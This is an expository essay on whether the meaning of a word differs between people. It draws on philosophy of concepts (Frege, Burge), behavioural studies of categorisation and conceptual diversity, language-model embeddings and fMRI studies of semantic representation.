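# Whether Word Meanings Differ from Brain to Brain, and What People and Machines Can Share

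## What does it mean to say that a word's meaning differs from brain to brain?

Speakers of a language use the same words, but they learned them in different places, from different people and while seeing different things. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how closely two people's understandings of the same word agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces one version of this question back to the philosopher John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experience the same colour differently. Researchers now also want to know whether an artificial intelligence model that uses a word correctly has anything inside it that corresponds to what people understand by that word.

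The term "quantum mechanics" refers to the physical theory that describes matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. A physicist who uses the term every day may think of wave equations, a laboratory and a calculation they can't solve. A student in the second week of a course thinks of a few formulas, a diagram of light passing through two slits and some worry about the exam. A novelist who has never solved one of the theory's equations thinks of parallel worlds, the idea that nothing is certain, and Schrödinger's cat, an imaginary cat that the theory seems to describe as both alive and dead until someone looks.

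Each of the three has a web of memories, images and beliefs behind the term that nobody else has in exactly that form. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) similarly says that a person's understanding of a concept reflects a history of encounters unique to that person. The loose claim that the term means something different in every brain is hard to deny but also hard to use, because it leaves open what exactly differs.

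### What stands behind a word

When the novelist writes "quantum mechanics", the word is a string of letters, the same string the physicist uses. Its reference is the thing in the world it picks out, in this case a scientific theory (the reference of "electron" would be a kind of particle). Its public definition is what a good dictionary or textbook gives, which is roughly what the community of speakers currently accepts. The novelist's conception is her own understanding of the theory, including her beliefs, images and associations, and it may be patchy or wrong. Her neural code is the pattern of activity, in particular cells, by which her brain represents the theory. In everyday talk, people use "what the word means to her" for the reference, the definition or the conception without distinguishing them, and this causes much of the puzzle.

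The German logician Gottlob Frege drew several of these distinctions in his 1892 essay on sense and reference. A name's reference is the object it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair". Both names stand for the same man, but "Orwell is Blair" can be news to a reader, while "Orwell is Orwell" cannot. Frege distinguished both sense and reference from the idea, the private image or feeling that a word stirs up in one person. He remarked that a painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name of Alexander the Great's horse, Bucephalus.

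He compared the situation to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference. The image inside the telescope is the sense: it shows the moon from one side only, but everyone who puts an eye to the instrument can see it. The image on each observer's retina is the idea, and it differs from observer to observer because their eyes do. By this scheme the physicist, the student and the novelist certainly have different ideas. Whether they also grasp different senses is a further question, and Frege did not rule it out. In a footnote he allowed that one speaker may think of Aristotle as the pupil of Plato and another as the man from Stagira who taught Alexander. He found this tolerable in ordinary language as long as both speakers refer to the same man, and out of place in a strict science. (Frege himself used "concept" for something else, the reference of a predicate such as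 "is a horse".)

The other distinction needed here, between a concept and a person's conception of it, comes from the American philosopher Tyler Burge. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis: he has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It is natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, the same disease the doctor was talking about. In Burge's later terms, the patient and doctor share the concept of arthritis but have different conceptions of it.

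According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, conceptions include remembered facts, typical examples, small theories of how a thing works, knowledge of what it is for, stereotypes, sensory images and emotions. Nearly all the differences between the novelist and the physicist in the story above are differences in conception.

Sawyer (2021), in *Concept pluralism in conceptual engineering*, builds on Burge and also separates a word's public meaning from the concept. In her account, public meaning comes from how a community uses a word and from its members' readiness to accept correction from one another, and it reflects what the community currently believes. The whole community can therefore be wrong. Someone who said in 1700 that whales are not fish would have gone against the usage of the time but spoken the truth. Sawyer does not extend this to every word. Nothing beyond usage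 settles what counts as juice, so two communities that apply "juice" to different ranges of drinks have different concepts. How far people with different conceptions can share a concept therefore depends on the word.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main answers: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from other things), or an abstract object (such as one of Frege's senses). As a working definition that is neutral between these, a concept is what two people would have in common if they understood a word in the same way.

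### Three claims of increasing strength

"The word means something different in every brain" could be any of three claims. The code claim is that different brains represent the same word by different patterns of activity. The association claim is that people connect the word with different memories, beliefs, images and judgements of similarity. The meaning claim is that people express different concepts by the word, so that when the physicist and the novelist both talk sincerely about quantum mechanics, they are not talking about quite the same thing. In its most extreme form, the meaning claim gives every speaker her own language, an idiolect in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) defines this as a language that could be completely specified from the intrinsic properties of a single person, without reference to her community. Some philosophers deny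 that such languages exist.

Recordings of brain activity are relevant to the claim that different brains encode the same word differently. At the level of single cells, the claim hardly needs an experiment, since no two people have the same cells. The open questions are how much activity patterns differ at a coarser scale, and whether those differences are stable or noise.

The evidence for the association claim is mostly behavioural. Researchers ask people to define a word, give examples, say what falls under it and how typical each case is, or judge how alike two things are. The answers need a baseline, because a person's whole conception does not come to mind every time. The Open Encyclopedia points out that someone planning to hunt birds draws on different knowledge from someone thinking of keeping them as pets. The same person may do both on different days. Two people differ in the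 relevant sense only if their answers differ from each other more than each person's own answers differ between occasions.

No scan or questionnaire alone can settle the claim about meaning, because the answer depends partly on what makes a word mean what it does. The way people handle disagreement provides some evidence. *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction* (Lalumera, 2013) discusses another of Burge's characters, a man who believes that sofas are really works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse under much weight. He picks out the same objects as everyone else and offers to test his theory. If he merely meant something else by "sofa", pointing this out would end the argument, as it does when one person means a river bank and another a place to keep money. But the argument would continue, because he wants to persuade people that they are wrong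 about sofas, so he and they must be talking about the same thing. The novelist could face a similar test if the physicist told her that the theory predicts some things with near certainty. If she answered "then I was mistaken", that would suggest they had shared a concept, whereas "that isn't what I was talking about" would suggest that they may not have. The test is only suggestive, since someone who accepts a correction may be changing how she uses the word at that moment and may have meant something different before.

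The code claim can be true while the meaning claim is false. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, holds that one concept can have different mental representations in different people, and he argues from this that concepts are not mental representations. Those who think they are can accept the differences by distinguishing types of representation from their instances, or tokens. Two people who write "chair" in different handwriting make different marks but write the same word, and two brains can likewise produce different instances of one type of representation. Different patterns of brain activity would imply different meanings only if the pattern itself fixed the meaning. That premise is too strong, because activity in a single brain also varies from one occasion to the next, so a person would mean something new by "chair" each time she used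 it.

Burge also asks readers to imagine the same patient with exactly the same bodily history, down to his sensations and the words he hears and speaks, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints too. There the patient's word does not mean arthritis, and Burge concludes that his thoughts are not about arthritis either. If that is right, even a perfect match of neural codes would not guarantee a match of meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* reports that few philosophers in the early twenty-first century denied the general view behind this argument, though the entry is sympathetic to Burge. The main question is whether a person can think about a thing while having an incomplete or mistaken grasp of what it is. Anyone who accepts that the patient's first fear was about arthritis already accepts most of what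 the argument requires.

It is more controversial to infer from differences in a word's associations that its meaning also differs from brain to brain. Semantic holists have reason to make this inference because they hold that a word's meaning depends on its links to all, or very many, of the speaker's other words and beliefs. Externalists such as Burge hold that meaning depends partly on the world and the speech community, so they do not have reason to make it.

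### Representations as lists of numbers

Comparing two brains, or a brain and a computer model, requires a more exact description than a web. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, and researchers can write it as a list of numbers. If an electrode next to each of two brain cells measures how far the cell's activity is above or below its usual level while a person reads a word, the two readings form a list of two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. Readings from two thousand cells would give a point in a space of two thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

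Suppose Ann's brain codes "photon" (a particle of light) as (3, 0), "wave" as (2, 1) and "cat" as (0, 3). Ben's brain codes the same three words as (0, 3), (−1, 2) and (−3, 0). None of Ben's codes matches Ann's code for the same word. Ben's code for "photon" is Ann's code for "cat", so someone who used Ann's codes to interpret Ben's brain activity while he read "photon" would conclude that he was thinking of a cat.

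The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. For Ann, "photon" and "wave" differ by 1 in each coordinate, so their distance is √(1 + 1) = √2. They also differ by 1 in each coordinate for Ben, so his distance is the same. The table shows that Ann's and Ben's distances match for the other pairs too. It also includes a third reader, Cleo, who codes "photon" as (3, 0), "wave" as (0, 3) and "cat" as (2, 1).

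| Pair of words | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| photon, wave | √2 | √2 | √18 |
| photon, cat | √18 | √18 | √2 |
| wave, cat | √8 | √8 | √8 |

A table like this, which records how similar a set of items are to one another for one person, brain or model, is called a similarity structure. Ann and Ben have different codes but the same similarity structure, since a photon is much like a wave and very unlike a cat for both of them. A quarter turn of the graph paper moves Ann's points onto Ben's, and a rule that does this is called an alignment map. Cleo has exactly the same code for "photon" as Ann, but her similarity structure is different. For her, photons are close to cats, as they might be for someone who first learned about quantum physics through Schrödinger's thought experiment. For these three words, the code claim is true of Ann and Ben but the association claim is not, while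 both claims are true of Ann and Cleo.

Psychologists have compared structures in this way for decades. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite 1970 work on second-order isomorphism, which Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named. It is a likeness between two sets of relations rather than between the things related. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, applies the idea to brains and models. Researchers compute a table for each system and measure how well the two tables correlate. The numbers can also come from people's judgments instead of from cells. In multidimensional scaling, people judge how alike pairs of things are, and a computer places the things in a space so that more similar things lie closer together. A questionnaire, a brain scan and a computer model have no parts in common, but they can all yield tables over the same list of words.

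A matching table of distances does not show that the words refer to the same things, however. "Violin", "cello" and "spade" might be separated by the distances √2, √18 and √8 in somebody's brain, but "violin" would still not refer to a photon. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that similarity methods leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world. Comparing more words helps with part of this problem, because three words give only three distances, which could match by accident, while a hundred give 4,950.

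### Brain scans and embeddings

Most of the numbers for living human brains come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When nerve cells in a region work harder, blood flow there rises and brings in more oxygen than the cells use. The scanner detects this change because oxygen alters the magnetic properties of blood. It produces one number for each small block of tissue, typically two or three millimetres across, and the numbers from thousands of blocks make up the list for a word. Researchers can use these lists to test whether a person's response to "photon" differs reliably from her response to "cat", and whether her similarity structure resembles someone else's. They cannot use them to read the neural code in the strict sense, because each block pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells and the signal peaks about five seconds after a word that took a fraction of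 a second to read. Brains also differ in shape and layout, so the same position in two scans may not hold corresponding tissue. Even a reliable pattern for "cat" may come from picturing a cat, from the sound of the word or from a moment of affection, so experimenters have to design their comparisons to tell these apart.

Language models provide the other common source of lists. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or a text, with similar meanings placed close together. The model learns where to place them from large amounts of writing, on the principle that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Durstewitz and Buehler distinguish several kinds. A static embedding gives each word one fixed list, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about money. The list is also the same for all speakers, so it cannot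 reveal differences between them. Newer models compute a new list for a word in each context, and a sentence embedding gives a single list for a whole utterance, after further training that places sentences of similar meaning close together. With sentence embeddings, a researcher can ask a hundred people what they understand by "quantum mechanics" and measure how far apart their answers are. These distances compare only the text of the answers, by a standard of similarity that the model learned from other people's writing, and a short answer leaves out most of what its writer knows. If two students copy the same sentence from a textbook, their answers have identical embeddings even if they understand the sentence quite differently.

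## How far do people differ in what they mean by everyday words?

In a classic experiment, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978, *Natural categories*) gave thirty Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The students judged all the pairs again in a separate session, and another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. On clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture, the students agreed with each other and gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about these items between sessions.

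Ordinary categories have many borderline members. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* describes an experiment in which people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely rejected sponges. They accepted seaweed as a vegetable but narrowly rejected tomatoes.

People can disagree about borderline cases without holding different beliefs about the things themselves. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalyzed the 1978 data and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with an item's typicality along a fairly regular curve. We would expect this if people say "yes" whenever an item is similar enough to the typical members of the category. Two students could then know all the same things about bookends and still disagree, because one requires slightly more similarity than the other. Hampton attributed exceptions to the curve partly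 to unfamiliar items and to loose associations that had affected the typicality ratings.

### Agreeing with others and with oneself

Typicality ratings, which score how good an example of a category something is, give finer information than yes-or-no answers. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people agreed closely in these ratings, for instance that a dog is a better example of an animal than a platypus is. Lawrence Barsalou disputed this in 1987. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) explains how both could have had sound data. Rosch compared the average ratings of one half of her participants with those of the other half, and averages over large groups can agree closely even when individuals don't. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the averages of two groups of fifty people will correlate at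 about 0.98 (50 × 0.45, divided by 1 + 49 × 0.45). Barsalou instead compared every person with every other person. Across twenty groups, the average correlation between two people ranged from 0.30 to 0.60.

Barsalou also had people rate the same items twice. When the delay was longer than an hour, up to a month, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80 on average. Different people's ratings agreed much less closely, so people's inconsistency in their own ratings doesn't fully explain the differences between them.

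Francis Bellezza found the same pattern in 1984 when he asked people to produce their own answers in two sessions a week apart. When they listed members of a category, the overlap was 0.69 between one person's two lists and 0.44 between two people's lists. When they listed the properties of a thing, the overlaps were about 0.50 and 0.20. People are less consistent when they have to come up with the answers themselves, but their answers in one session still match their own answers in the other more closely than they match another person's.

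Barsalou concluded, more radically, from the wavering that stable concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction" and that people assemble a concept when they need one, from whatever knowledge the situation brings up. He noted that American students named robins and sparrows as typical birds, but swans and peacocks when he asked them to take a Chinese point of view. Scott objects that these students were probably judging a different category, birds as the Chinese see them, so their concept of a bird need not have changed. Scott also points out that people wavered mostly over items in the middle of the scale, where ratings of 4 and 5 may express the same opinion, and that they wavered less when they ranked the items instead. Barsalou's figures come from his summary of his own unpublished studies, so nobody can check them in detail. But the gap between self-agreement and agreement with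 others doesn't depend on who is right about long-term memory, and Bellezza found it independently.

### How many concepts of a penguin?

Correlations show how much two people differ, but not whether the population falls into a few groups or many. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the concepts that people attach to the same word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online work platform. Half judged animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), and the other half judged ten American politicians, including Abraham Lincoln, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Each participant had one target word, so about ninety people judged each word.

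A participant whose word was "finch" answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. The nine other animals form 36 pairs, and each pair appeared twice, for 72 questions in total. After each answer, the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Participants answered both copies of a question the same way 88% of the time.

Marti and colleagues then represented each person's answers as a string of 36 ones and zeros, and clustered people who had judged the same word by how similar their strings were. The hard part is choosing the number of clusters. A single cluster would hide any real differences, while a separate cluster for every person would fit the answers perfectly but be useless.

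The researchers struck this balance with a statistical model called the Chinese restaurant process, named for the image of diners who are more likely to sit at a busy table. Suppose ten people already sit at tables of five, three and two. Before her answers are considered, an eleventh person joins these tables with probabilities of 5/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and starts a new table with a probability of 1/11. Her answers then change the odds, so that she is unlikely to join a table of people who answered very differently. The researchers set the model's noise level so that two people at the same table would give the same answer 88% of the time. By this standard, two people share a concept if they agree about as often as one person agrees with herself, or on about 32 of the 36 questions.

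The model found 5 to 13 clusters for the animal words and 9 to 19 for the politicians. These numbers alone don't show how often two people differ, because clusters vary in size. If three clusters hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the population, the chance that two random people both come from the largest is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The chances for the smaller two are 0.09 and 0.04, so the total chance that two people share a cluster is 0.38. With eleven clusters, the chance can be higher. It is about 0.64 if one cluster holds 80% of the people and the other ten hold 2% each.

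The chance that two people share a cluster ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animal words in the experiment, and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Seven equal clusters would give 14%. A chance of 70% requires at least 70% of people to be in one cluster, so for at least one animal a large majority shared a concept by this strict standard. Celeste Kidd, the paper's senior author, put the chance for "penguin" at about 12% in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, slightly below the paper's lowest figure for animals.

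To estimate how many concepts exist outside the sample, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a biologist's net contains many species that she has caught only once, there are probably others that she hasn't caught at all. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

where S is the number of clusters in the sample, n the number of people, f₁ the number of clusters with one person and f₂ the number with two. Ninety people in nine clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, would give 9 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 13. Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction for clusters of three and four people. Their estimates ran from about 5 to 50 concepts per word, and their abstract puts the result at ten to thirty variants at least.

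The researchers argue that noise can't have produced the clusters, since their model allows for it. This is right for wavering within one sitting, but both copies of each question came up in the same session, when participants could still remember their first answers. Barsalou and Bellezza waited days or weeks before asking again. If the participants in the cluster study had repeated only 75% of their answers a month later, a model with that noise level would probably have found fewer clusters.

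The model also applies the average level of consistency to everyone, so a participant who clicked carelessly would fit badly into every cluster and could end up in one of her own, which would raise the species estimate. Marti and colleagues did not exclude any participants. The estimate could also be too low. As they point out, 36 questions about nine other animals are a coarse test, and a longer one might separate people whom this one grouped together. The exact number of concepts of a penguin is therefore unreliable, but the finding that people's answers fall into several groups is better supported.

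### What 50% agreement means

Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical question. The 50% figure needs careful interpretation, although it looks strikingly low beside the 88% self-consistency.

When a question has two options, and a share p of people pick the penguin while the rest pick the whale, the chance that two of them agree is p² + (1 − p)². An even split gives 0.50, a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.68, and no split gives less than 0.50, apart from a tiny correction in small samples. An average of 33% for some word therefore can't be plain agreement between pairs of people, and the paper doesn't explain what other statistic it is. Plain agreement couldn't average 50% either unless nearly every question split people about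 evenly, and the paper's results include questions on which 80% or more of the participants gave the same answer.

A later experiment offers a cleaner comparison between how often people agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. In a preprint, Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to choose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of a word. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The published counts imply that two random participants agreed on about 64% of the 18 questions. When participants answered three of the questions again in the same session, they gave the same answer 89% of the time. The researchers designed the questions to bring out differences, so the 64% figure doesn't measure agreement about words in general, but the gap is in the same direction as in all the earlier results.

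### Whether a different judgement is a different meaning

Someone who compares ancestry will say that a penguin is more similar to a chicken than to a whale, while someone who compares where the animals find food may choose the whale, even if both people know the same facts about all three animals. Each person could use the same kind of comparison for all 72 questions, so consistent answers don't rule out this explanation for their different answers. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on which features people compare. They reply that different answers still indicate some underlying difference, which is true, but the difference may be in how people interpreted the question.

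Partly for this reason, a second experiment used a different task. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and 1,000 others then said whether each of 105 of these adjectives applied to each of two animals or two politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most also agreed that Trump is rich and not humble, but they split over whether he is interesting. Self-consistency was 86%, and the model found 6 to 11 clusters for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, close to the earlier numbers.

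Marti and colleagues add that the cluster counts for individual words matched well between the experiments, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. This is weaker support than it appears, because the cosine of two lists of positive numbers is high whenever the numbers within each list don't vary much. Two unrelated lists with ranges like these would typically score about 0.9. The similar overall ranges are better evidence. Even so, the researchers concede that people who disagree about whether Trump is interesting may differ over the word "interesting" rather than Trump.

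Kidd's example in Scientific American is that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. Someone who has watched penguins waddle may think they are heavy, while someone who has read about birds' light skeletons may think they are light. Weighing a penguin would settle the disagreement, and neither person would conclude that she had meant a different kind of bird. In Burge's terms, they share a concept but have different conceptions of it. Marti and colleagues write that most people one meets won't share one's concept of a penguin, but they use "concept" for what a person's judgements reveal, so much of the difference they found is in conceptions. Susan Gelman, a psychologist who took no part in the research, similarly told the magazine that people share something, though what they attach to a word may be more idiosyncratic than researchers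 had thought.

Other disputes are harder to attribute to differences in belief. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable rather than a fruit for tax purposes, on the ground that the law follows the ordinary meaning of words. The disagreement was about what the word "vegetable" covers, and learning more about tomatoes would not have settled it. Sawyer's example of two communities that apply "juice" to different drinks is similar, as are McCloskey and Glucksberg's borderline cases. The best evidence that people apply everyday words to different things therefore comes from the edges of categories, where the same person may also give different answers on different occasions.

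Marti and colleagues write that their data don't support the strongest reading, that each use of a concept is distinct or "entirely idiosyncratic", because people fell into groups and answered consistently. Their conclusion lies between everyone sharing one concept and each speaker having a private one.

### Guessing how many others agree

Participants in the 2023 study expected about two thirds of people to agree with their answers, whether nobody else did or 80% did. Even among people with the rarest answers, most believed they were in the majority. The guesses rose reliably only when actual agreement was above about 80%. Across all questions, the rank correlation between guessed and actual agreement was 0.45, so people had some sense of the differences, but they recognised little besides the most obvious cases.

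Marti and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards the belief that others share one's semantics. But estimating two thirds is less irrational than that suggests. Someone who has no idea how others will answer might consider every split between the two options equally likely. Her only evidence is her own answer. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of probability, she should expect (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two thirds, of the population to answer as she did.

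The participants may not have reasoned like this, and they did know something about other people. But the result shows that they could seldom tell their unusual answers from their common ones. This matters more for communication than an average that is somewhat too high, because a speaker who can't tell which of her assumptions are unusual doesn't know when to explain herself.

### One definition from each person

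Choosing between two animals limits people to the researcher's questions. Durstewitz and Buehler instead asked 125 participants to define nine words in their own words, by completing sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters. Three of the words named living things (plant, flower, rose), three named artefacts (clothing, jacket, blazer) and three named social activities (game, board game, chess). After removing the opening words, they turned each definition into a sentence embedding of 768 numbers.

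For every pair of people they took the cosine of the two embeddings, c, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They turned it into a distance, d = (1 − c) / 2. A statistical model then splits the distance between persons i and j into four parts:

d = α + aᵢ + aⱼ + ε

Here α is the average distance for the word, aᵢ and aⱼ are the amounts by which each person tends to be farther from (or closer to) everybody else, and ε is whatever is left over for that particular pair. Sharedness is 1 − α. Idiosyncrasy is the portion of the variation in distances that comes from the personal terms:

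I = 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the personal terms, which count twice because there are two people in a pair, and σ² is the variance of the remainder.

| Word | Sharedness | Idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|
| plant | 0.787 | 0.687 |
| flower | 0.814 | 0.701 |
| rose | 0.846 | 0.695 |
| clothing | 0.809 | 0.666 |
| jacket | 0.847 | 0.725 |
| blazer | 0.833 | 0.690 |
| game | 0.789 | 0.646 |
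| board game | 0.815 | 0.697 |
| chess | 0.822 | 0.689 |

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Definitions of different words also score fairly high on this measure, so these figures don't mean that people share 79% and 85% of the meaning. Definitions of "rose" and "jacket" score about 0.67 on average, and definitions of "rose" and "flower" score about 0.80, slightly higher than two people's definitions of "plant". Within each group the broadest word had the lowest sharedness, perhaps because people can think of more kinds of plant than of rose when they start to write. But with only one word of each type, any other difference between the words could be responsible.

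Idiosyncrasy ranged from 0.646 for "game" to 0.725 for "jacket". Durstewitz and Buehler present this as support for the claim that individuals hold stable personal representations, but the study can't show stability because each participant defined each word only once. If a participant happened to write an odd sentence about jackets, that sentence entered all of her comparisons and increased her distance from everyone else. The model would treat this as a personal trait, even if all 125 people had identical conceptions and merely phrased them with more or less care. To separate a lasting conception from the wording of one occasion, the researchers would have to ask the same people again, as Bellezza did, and check whether a person's second definition is closer to her first than to other people's.

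The measure also has little to do with idiosyncrasy in the everyday sense. A high value means that some definitions are reliably more eccentric than others, not that everyone has their own meaning. Suppose three people give nearly the same definition of "game" and a fourth writes about something else. The fourth person explains all the variation in the distances, so idiosyncrasy is close to 1, although three of the four agree. If all four instead write completely different definitions that are about equally far apart, no one stands out, so idiosyncrasy is close to 0.

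A better test of whether the definitions capture something personal is whether they predict their writers' other choices. Durstewitz and Buehler used each definition to predict its writer's choices between the two descriptions, assuming she would choose the one whose embedding was closer to her definition's. The predictions were right 63.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, another participant's definition predicted her choices with 60.6% accuracy. The difference of 2.4 percentage points was probably not due to chance (95% interval 0.8 to 4.0), but most of the predictive power came from what the definitions had in common. For example, 114 of 115 people found a T-shirt a better match for "clothing" than a pair of shoes, which is predictable without a personal definition. Someone who had seen the results and always named the more popular answer would have been right about 72%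 of the time.

The small personal advantage may understate how different the participants' conceptions were, because the definitions were so short. Durstewitz and Buehler also note that people asked for a definition may write something like a dictionary entry, even if the instructions ask for their own understanding. About four fifths of the participants weren't native speakers of English, though all had to have an advanced command of it, so part of the variation may come from vocabulary. One participant described chess as a type of food, probably confusing the word with "cheese", and the researchers left that definition out. Such cases were rare, since the researchers discarded only thirteen definitions in all, several of them for being too garbled or too thin.

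### Evidence from ordinary writing

In *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, Johns (2024) built a separate language model for each person from their posts on Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums, rather than using questionnaires or short answers. Language models usually learn word meanings from the pooled writing of many people, but Johns observed that people's experience with language differs radically. Each model counts which words occur near each other, so "plant" gets different numbers from a user who writes about soil and pots than from one who writes about turbines and shifts. Durstewitz and Buehler report that Johns found little agreement between different people's models and considerably more within each person's own writing.

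The method covers thousands of words as people use them, but Durstewitz and Buehler point to a serious confound. Reddit users choose their forums and adapt their language to the audience there. The gardener and the power engineer may understand "plant" in the same two senses but write about different ones. Topic could also explain much of the consistency in each person's usage over time, since someone who posts about gardening in March will probably still do so in June. A fair comparison would need text in which both people write about the same subject for the same readers, and no such text exists for most pairs of users.

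Johns also found more variation between people for abstract words than for concrete ones, as one would expect if shared physical objects keep people's conceptions similar. Wang and Bi (2021) found the same for 90 words in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, using both ratings and brain scans. The effect may be small, however. In a follow-up to the study of definitions, Durstewitz calculated sharedness for 7,619 nouns from a large collection of free associations, in which people write down the first three words that a cue brings to mind. Concrete nouns had higher sharedness, but the correlation was only 0.166, so concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation in sharedness. He also tested whether people of similar age, or from similar latitudes, had more similar associations for selected words. The correlations varied by word and reached about 0.20 at most.

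Free associations are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on how people search their memory as well as on what is in it. For *Individual Differences in Semantic Network Structure*, Laurino and Wulff (2026) had 360 adults aged 20 to 78 give free associations for 100 words and judge how closely words are related, then built a network of words for each person from each task. People's networks differed substantially in how densely and how tightly the words were linked. But each person's two networks matched only partly, so some of the apparent difference between people in either task comes from the task itself.

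## Do different brains represent the same word differently?

Researchers can use brain scans to compare people without asking them to judge or define anything. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) scanned seven people while they listened to more than two hours of true personal stories from The Moth Radio Hour, an American programme. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of word each small block of brain tissue, or voxel, responds to, and whether this is similar across brains.

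They first described every word by 985 numbers. Each number reflects how often the word occurs near one of 985 common English words, such as "above", "worry" or "mother", in a large collection of text. "Month" and "week" occur in similar company, so their lists correlate at 0.74, while the lists for "month" and "tall" correlate at −0.22. A separate regression for each voxel then estimated how each of the 985 features affects its signal. In simplified form:

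predicted signal = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₉₈₅f₉₈₅

The f's are the features of the words the person has just heard, and the w's are the voxel's weights, which together make up its tuning. A voxel whose weights are high for features typical of "child" and "mother" responds when a story mentions family. The researchers added terms to account for speech sounds and speaking rate. They tested the models by predicting each person's responses to a ten-minute story that they hadn't used to estimate the weights. The predictions succeeded in large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes.

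Each person's scan has too many voxels, tens of thousands, to compare their weights one by one, so Huth and colleagues looked for the few dimensions along which the tuning of all the voxels varied most. At least four dimensions explained more of this variation than chance would in six of the listeners, and three did in the seventh. The strongest dimension separates people and social life from physical description. Words such as "child", "despised", "lethal" and "schools" lie towards one end, and "fingers", "four" and "stadium" towards the other. When the researchers coloured each brain by these dimensions, the maps looked broadly alike. In the parietal lobe, for example, areas that respond to social words lie in the centre, with areas for numbers, sights and touch around them.

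The researchers also built an atlas from six people's scans and used it to predict a seventh person's responses. They needed only the shape of that person's cortex and the positions of some landmark regions. The predictions improved as the researchers divided the cortex more finely, up to 192 areas in the left hemisphere and 128 in the right, so fairly detailed features of the map carried over to a new brain.

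The seven listeners shared a layout of broad topics. Two people could have a region for social words in the same place and still respond differently to "aunt". The atlas can't reveal such differences, because it lets each area's position and size vary between people but gives the area the same average tuning in everyone. It would predict the responses of a person with unusual tuning less accurately. Huth and colleagues write that the dimensions their listeners didn't share reflect a mixture of individual differences, scanner noise and the statistics of the stories.

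### Telling a personal pattern from noise

Two scans of one person reading the same word also differ, because heads move, attention wanders and the scanner's signal drifts. To show that people's brains represent a word differently, researchers therefore have to scan each person at least twice, as with questionnaires, and find that her scans match each other better than they match anyone else's.

Early attempts to identify words from brain activity suggested that each person's brain represents words partly in its own way. *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation Based on the Underlying Brain Codes* reports that, for the participants whose words a computer identified best, accuracy fell when the computer had learned from other people's scans instead of their own.

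Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, applied the full test to 45 people who each listened to four stories of about 7 to 14 minutes. They studied concreteness, a property of words, rather than single words. Concreteness is the degree to which people can experience what a word stands for through the senses or action, so "dog" is concrete and "idea" is abstract. For each voxel, they estimated how much the signal rose or fell with the concreteness of the words in a story, allowing for how common and emotional the words were and how loud the speech was. The estimates within each brain region formed one pattern per person and story.

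They compared these patterns across different stories and calculated

reliability = match with oneself − average match with others

which averaged 0.09 for concreteness. They also counted how often a person's pattern resembled her own pattern from other stories more than anybody else's. In the average region this happened for 16.5% of people, against 2.2% by chance (one in 45). So there is a stable personal component, though no single region would usually be enough to pick a person out.

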